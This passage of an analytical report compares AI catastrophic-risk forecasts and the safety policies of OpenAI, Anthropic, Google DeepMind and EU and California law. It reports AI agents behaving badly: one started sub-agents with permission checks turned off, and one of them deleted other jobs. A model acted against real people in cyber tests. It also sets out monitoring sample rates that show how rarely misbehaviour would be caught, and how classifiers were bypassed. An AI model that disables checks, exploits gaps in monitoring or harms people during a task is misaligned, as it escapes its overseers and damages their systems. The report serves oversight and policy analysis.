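Casper and colleagues count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A definition like this implies an exchange rate between lives and money. If 50 deaths are as bad as $1 billion in damage, each death is equivalent to $20 million in damage. The other definitions imply very different dollar values per death.

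| Event | Deaths | Damage | Implied price of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in the Delphi survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Outbreak in forecasts made around the 153-person laboratory trial | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Major attack in the Belfer Center's study | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Major AI-driven event in the 2026 forecasts | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

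The highest price per death implied by these limits is 20,000 times the lowest. The researchers didn't intend the limits as prices, but the limits still affect which risks look worst. Under the Delphi definition, a purely financial disaster counts as a catastrophe fairly easily, which makes cyber risk look worse. In the 2026 forecasts, a cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would not count, while a poisoning that killed 50 people would. Estimating deaths and damage separately would avoid the problem and let readers apply their own price per death.

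### How far to trust the forecasters

No one can check a forecast of a rare disaster in time to use the result. If there is no human-caused epidemic in 2028, that will fit a forecast of 0.03%, 0.3% or 3% almost equally well. Forecasters' records on other questions are the best available substitute.

One such record comes from the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

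| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Even the superforecasters expected three times as many successes with AI models as there were. They did much better than the virologists, although the groups were small and chance could explain part of the difference. Expertise in the subject apparently did not guarantee a good forecast, which is another reason for caution about the Delphi results.

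The experts in the 2025 epidemic study underestimated what existing AI models could do, and the institute notes that scores on AI tests have often risen faster than forecasters expected. Forecasters seem to underestimate how quickly models improve and overestimate how much beginners can achieve with them. These errors might partly cancel out in an estimate of biological risk, but nobody knows by how much.

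The same 77 people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including an accidental release, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

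This is only a modest reason to prefer the lower estimates, because people who are good at predicting a laboratory trial may not be good at predicting terrorism. The range of answers also narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's estimates, so some may have moved towards the group.

The cyber forecasts deserve more trust, at least for ordinary crime, because the FBI publishes a new total every year and forecasters can learn from their mistakes. The 2026 prediction of $25 billion to $31 billion can soon be checked this way. Forecasts about autonomy deserve the least trust, since there are no past catastrophes to learn from and the Delphi experts disagreed especially strongly about misalignment and dangerous capabilities. A planner could reasonably act on a tenfold difference that several groups of forecasters agree on, but a difference as small as that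 between 0.2% and 0.3% doesn't justify moving money from one risk to another.

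## How priorities are set in company policies and law, and what follows from them

AI companies have to decide which risks to prepare for before better forecasts are available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that names the risks they watch most closely. All three policies cover biological weapons and automated AI research, but they treat hacking differently. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", its highest threshold for cyber capability, while Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold.

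### What the three policies cover

The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Two thresholds | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons | One threshold |
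| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | None | One threshold |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold | Two thresholds |
| Misaligned action | Studied, without a threshold | Rated in each risk report | Two provisional thresholds |
| Manipulation of people | None | None | One threshold |

OpenAI tracks a risk if the harm is plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Testers must also be able to measure the capability, a requirement that hacking meets most easily of the three risks. Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capability each would require.

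The companies also differ in what they must do when a model crosses a threshold. At OpenAI, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards strong enough for a Critical model. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a Critical rating. Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has crossed a threshold, it has to write a safety case, which is a documented argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

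Anthropic's thresholds have fewer automatic consequences than they used to. The company built its original 2023 policy on "if-then" commitments, which required fixed safeguards once a model reached a given capability. In February 2026, it said it was replacing many of these commitments with nonbinding public goals on which it grades itself (Anthropic, 2026). One reason was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had come out by the time they ended. Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone.

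In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic plans to extend its existing biological protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection if a model could significantly help a moderately resourced team create a new and far deadlier weapon. The company thinks models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its security and monitoring goals by then.

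### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

In an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic explains that it prefers to study a few risks in depth, partly because safeguards developed for them may also work against others. It chooses them by these criteria:

- The possible damage is very large and reasonably likely.
- AI clearly adds to the danger from existing technology.
- The scenario makes sense in the light of history. Attacks that have been rare or have done less damage get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.
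- Work on the risk would help with other risks, or the harm would come with too little warning for people to respond.

The appendix mentions cyberattacks as something Anthropic's threat intelligence researchers monitor, but gives no explicit reason for leaving them off the list. Cyberattacks easily meet the requirement that AI adds to the danger, since criminals and spies already use models to attack faster and reach more victims. Warning time counts against including them, because a company can watch cyberattacks get worse from month to month but may get no warning of an engineered pandemic before it begins.

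Severity is probably the biggest obstacle. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of ransomware that cost $300 billion might not qualify, but it would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two companies could therefore disagree about whether hacking needs a threshold even if they agreed about what a model can do.

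Anthropic does not apply this standard strictly. It includes sabotage by its own models because sabotage could make other disasters more likely. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance and sabotage would raise this to 3%. Sabotage then adds half as much expected harm as the original risk, even if the sabotage itself hurts nobody. Hacking could be included for the same reason, since someone who used a model to steal another model's weights could run the stolen model without its biological safeguards. Anthropic addresses part of this danger by treating the theft of its own weights as a security problem.

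*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes the company as saying that cyber capabilities "require significant investigation". Sixteen months later, version 3 of the policy still had no cyber threshold.

Mowshowitz calls it "odd, even now" to leave cyber out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with it in practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog rud.is, strengthens the objection. It finds that cyber has no chapter or rating of its own in Anthropic's August assessment, but drove more of the changes in it than anything else, affecting the misalignment rating, data retention and protection against theft.

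Anthropic kept Mythos from general release when tests showed a large jump in hacking ability, even though no threshold required this. But a company that restricts a model voluntarily can also lift the restriction whenever it chooses. Outsiders can at least test a model against OpenAI's definition of Critical, as when Irregular saw Astra fail against fully hardened targets. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore fair. Anthropic could address it by stating in advance how much hacking ability would require stronger safeguards, and could still keep cyber below biology on its list.

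### Anthropic's ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic rates each of its four priority risks in words. Three of the four ratings have risen since February.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low but not negligible |
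| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

**Misalignment.** Anthropic rated this risk very low when it released Mythos 5, then raised the rating to low in August because of reports about how models had behaved in cyber tests, including AISI's, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, reported that senior staff had disagreed about the change. Anthropic kept the rating at low for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined these terms. The change is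 therefore stronger evidence of a drop in Anthropic's confidence than of any particular increase in risk.

**Automated research.** Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models. It now also uses CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the underlying cause of problems its staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would mean a model could replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed by October, which suggests the August rating may already be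 out of date.

rud.is describes the automated research rating as unchanged, but Anthropic's February table put it at "very low". The difference may come from later edits. In May, METR (2026) published a review of this part of the February report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Anthropic changed its rating for known weapons after discovering that its biological safeguards had not covered its contractors. It also corrected the February rating, because the gap had already existed then.

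The rating for new weapons stayed the same, but Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" a capable group, and now applies to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may already give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might have met the old one.

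The new wording may describe the danger better, because an expert who works a little faster is less worrying than a team that no longer needs the expert. Mowshowitz accepts the team without an expert as the main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook others. He also expects any AI company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. That makes a threshold less useful as a promise, since the company can rewrite it just when it would start to restrict the company.

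A risk can be rated low and still deserve high priority. Mowshowitz reports that, for new weapons, Anthropic assumes each capable group has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop one and a 1–10% chance of succeeding if it tries. If a group succeeds, Anthropic puts the chance that the weapon is used, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance per decade of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten groups, it would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, the range Anthropic cites.

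The top of that range is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic calculates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. A 0.2% yearly chance of an event ten times as damaging would double those expected losses. Mowshowitz thinks several of the estimates are too low, especially the chance that a finished weapon escapes by accident.

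### Biology: classifiers, and eleven months without them

Anthropic's main defence against biological misuse is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Staff vet scientists who need an exemption, and the company pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

Anthropic has also automated the search for weaknesses in its classifiers. Its system tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions past three generations of classifiers, and in all 24 combinations it did at least as well as the best human attempt. It took one or two days, while the human testers had weeks or months. Anthropic can now check a new classifier much more quickly, but an attacker with a strong model might automate the same search.

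These measures only help if the classifiers are running. Anthropic began using them with its stronger biological protections in May 2025, but from then until April 2026 they blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so nobody saw any warnings.

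Outside companies had vetted the contractors, often with checks too weak to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these companies. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so they could have asked for help with a weapon.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own staff had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorised safety tests. Employees read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

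Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects a weapons project to need repeated help over weeks. Mowshowitz disagrees with that reasoning. Someone stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer. The search is still reassuring because it covered all the contractors' messages, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous ones.

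Biology had clear thresholds, well-developed safeguards and more than two years of attention in Anthropic's policy, but the company still overlooked one route to its models for eleven months and published its February rating without considering that route. Anthropic now thinks other such gaps are more likely than it had assumed. Other developers may also have them, because a classifier's test results don't cover traffic that bypasses it.

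### Cyber: vetted access and restricted release

Blocking dangerous requests is harder in cyber because defenders make the same requests as attackers. A company that wants to repair its software and a gang that wants to break into it may both ask a model to find the flaws. Developers therefore pay more attention to who is asking.

Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Fable 5 is public and has classifiers that block a wide range of requests. Mythos 5 has identical weights but fewer restrictions. It is available only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with the members of Project Glasswing, who use it to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme works similarly.

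Vetting fails if an unapproved person gets an approved person's access. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to its models. The key let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and found that nobody had taken the model's weights.

Theft of the weights would be worse, because a thief could remove the restrictions altogether. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not the most capable state hackers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so restricting access to Mythos 5 would not protect against someone who had stolen the public model.

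A rival could also copy some of a model's ability by training its own model on the first model's answers. Anthropic counts this as successful if the rival collects about 10,000 transcripts and its model gets better at coding, hacking or biology. To make this harder, Anthropic has a smaller model rewrite some of the visible text that reveals how Fable 5 works through a task. In tests, this clearly reduced what a copy learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

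Anthropic also wants to keep customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models. An attacker can split a break-in into requests that each look harmless, so a filter that checks requests one at a time may miss the plan. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. The same records would help it detect a biological weapons project. Customers who handle medical or financial data may object to having it stored.

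rud.is argues that equally capable open-weight models, such as GLM 5.3, are already freely available. If so, there would be little point in restricting Mythos 5. The post gives no test results to support this. AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, so the claim is more plausible for that model than for the stronger Mythos 5. Restricted release probably gives defenders a few months' head start, which is useful only if they install repairs during that time.

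### Autonomy: isolation and monitoring

To guard against misaligned models, companies have to watch their own systems as well as their customers. Before Anthropic staff could use Model 2 widely, the company held a formal review and tried the model in a few better-controlled settings. Mowshowitz welcomes this because a dangerous model could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. But he points out that the review was short and relied mainly on evidence from earlier versions.

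Other models then check samples of what Anthropic's agents do. rud.is lists the shares:

| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Reasoning by the most common types of agent | All |
| Other reasoning that involves tools | 5% |
| Potentially harmful actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
| All remaining traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

If an agent misbehaves in ten separate actions, a monitor that checks a random 25% of actions has a 94% chance of examining at least one of the ten. At 0.2%, the chance is 2%, and even 100 such actions would raise it to 18%. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the new misalignment rating all occurred in traffic that Anthropic checked at the 0.2% rate. That can be true only of incidents on Anthropic's own systems, because AISI ran its tests itself.

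Some agents are not monitored at all. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted many other jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete its own work and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, although monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of those computers.

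Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development, and to have AI examine them for problems, by January 2027. It may reach the threshold for automated research before then, and research could then speed up while large parts of it remain unmonitored.

### What European and Californian law cover

The European Union and California have written similar lists of risks into law, and unlike Anthropic's policy, both lists include cyberattacks. The EU's list is in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which helps developers meet their obligations under the AI Act. California's is in SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

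| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such weapons |
| Cyber | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Autonomy | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model | A model evading its developer's or user's control |
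| Other risks | Harmful manipulation | Serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Level of harm | Significant effects on public health, safety, rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

The European and Californian definitions of cyber risk differ more than they first appear to. Suppose a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital network, with gang members choosing the targets and approving each step. The European definition covers this because it includes help for human attackers, but California's SB 53 might not, because the gang is supervising the model. In many of the operations Anthropic has investigated, people still chose the targets, so SB 53 could miss a common kind of AI-assisted attack even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

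California's numerical thresholds make its definition easier to apply, but they can exclude incidents that are important warnings. The Hugging Face attack, for example, killed nobody and had no reported damage close to $1 billion. The European definition has no such minimum, which makes it easier to act on smaller incidents but leaves more room to argue about what counts as "significant".

Neither set of rules requires a developer to stop at a particular level of capability. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. The AI Act obligations behind the Code are binding, and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines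 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These laws narrow the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's own policy has no cyber threshold, but its separate legal compliance framework covers hacking, so it must still assess cyber risk for regulators. In the policy framework it proposed to governments in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also called for public investment to make both biological attacks and cyberattacks harder to carry out.

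### How staff, money and testing are divided

Companies rarely publish how many people or how much money they devote to each risk, but their public goals give some indication. In October 2026, Anthropic's remaining safety goals included better security throughout the company, central records of AI development, and automatic investigation of misuse, starting with cyberattacks. It had completed and removed a goal on testing its biological classifiers, and had retired its main alignment goal while it considered a replacement. Cyber and security therefore feature heavily in Anthropic's plans, even though its policy has no cyber threshold. But the goals describe new work, so they leave out the cost of running the biological classifiers every day.

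Governments also state their priorities without giving a full breakdown. When the US government reorganised its AI testing centre in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain's AISI tests models for cyber, biological and autonomy risks. Cyber tests are much quicker and cheaper to repeat than laboratory trials, so even equal budgets would produce much more evidence about hacking than about biology.

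Anthropic keeps its list of risks short to avoid spreading its efforts too thin. Mowshowitz worries that the short list will draw attention away from everything else. Both assume that work on one risk takes resources from another, and some evidence supports this. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of a project on isolated computer systems by four and a half months to free resources for more general security. Human attention is also limited. After automatic filtering, Anthropic's researchers read only about 50 suspicious records of agents' work each week.

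However, the postponed project and the work that replaced it both concerned security, so this does not show that cyber took resources from biology or the reverse. Many safeguards also address more than one of these risks. Securing a model's weights helps keep them from hackers, would-be bioterrorists and a model that tries to copy itself. Analyzing many requests together can reveal both a computer break-in and a weapons project.

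The argument that work on one risk takes resources from the others is more convincing when the work helps with only one risk. A biologist who spends a month designing a laboratory trial can't spend that month studying why agents cheat. The argument explains the classifier gap less well, because Anthropic had already built and paid for the classifiers but had not checked that they ran everywhere people could use the models.
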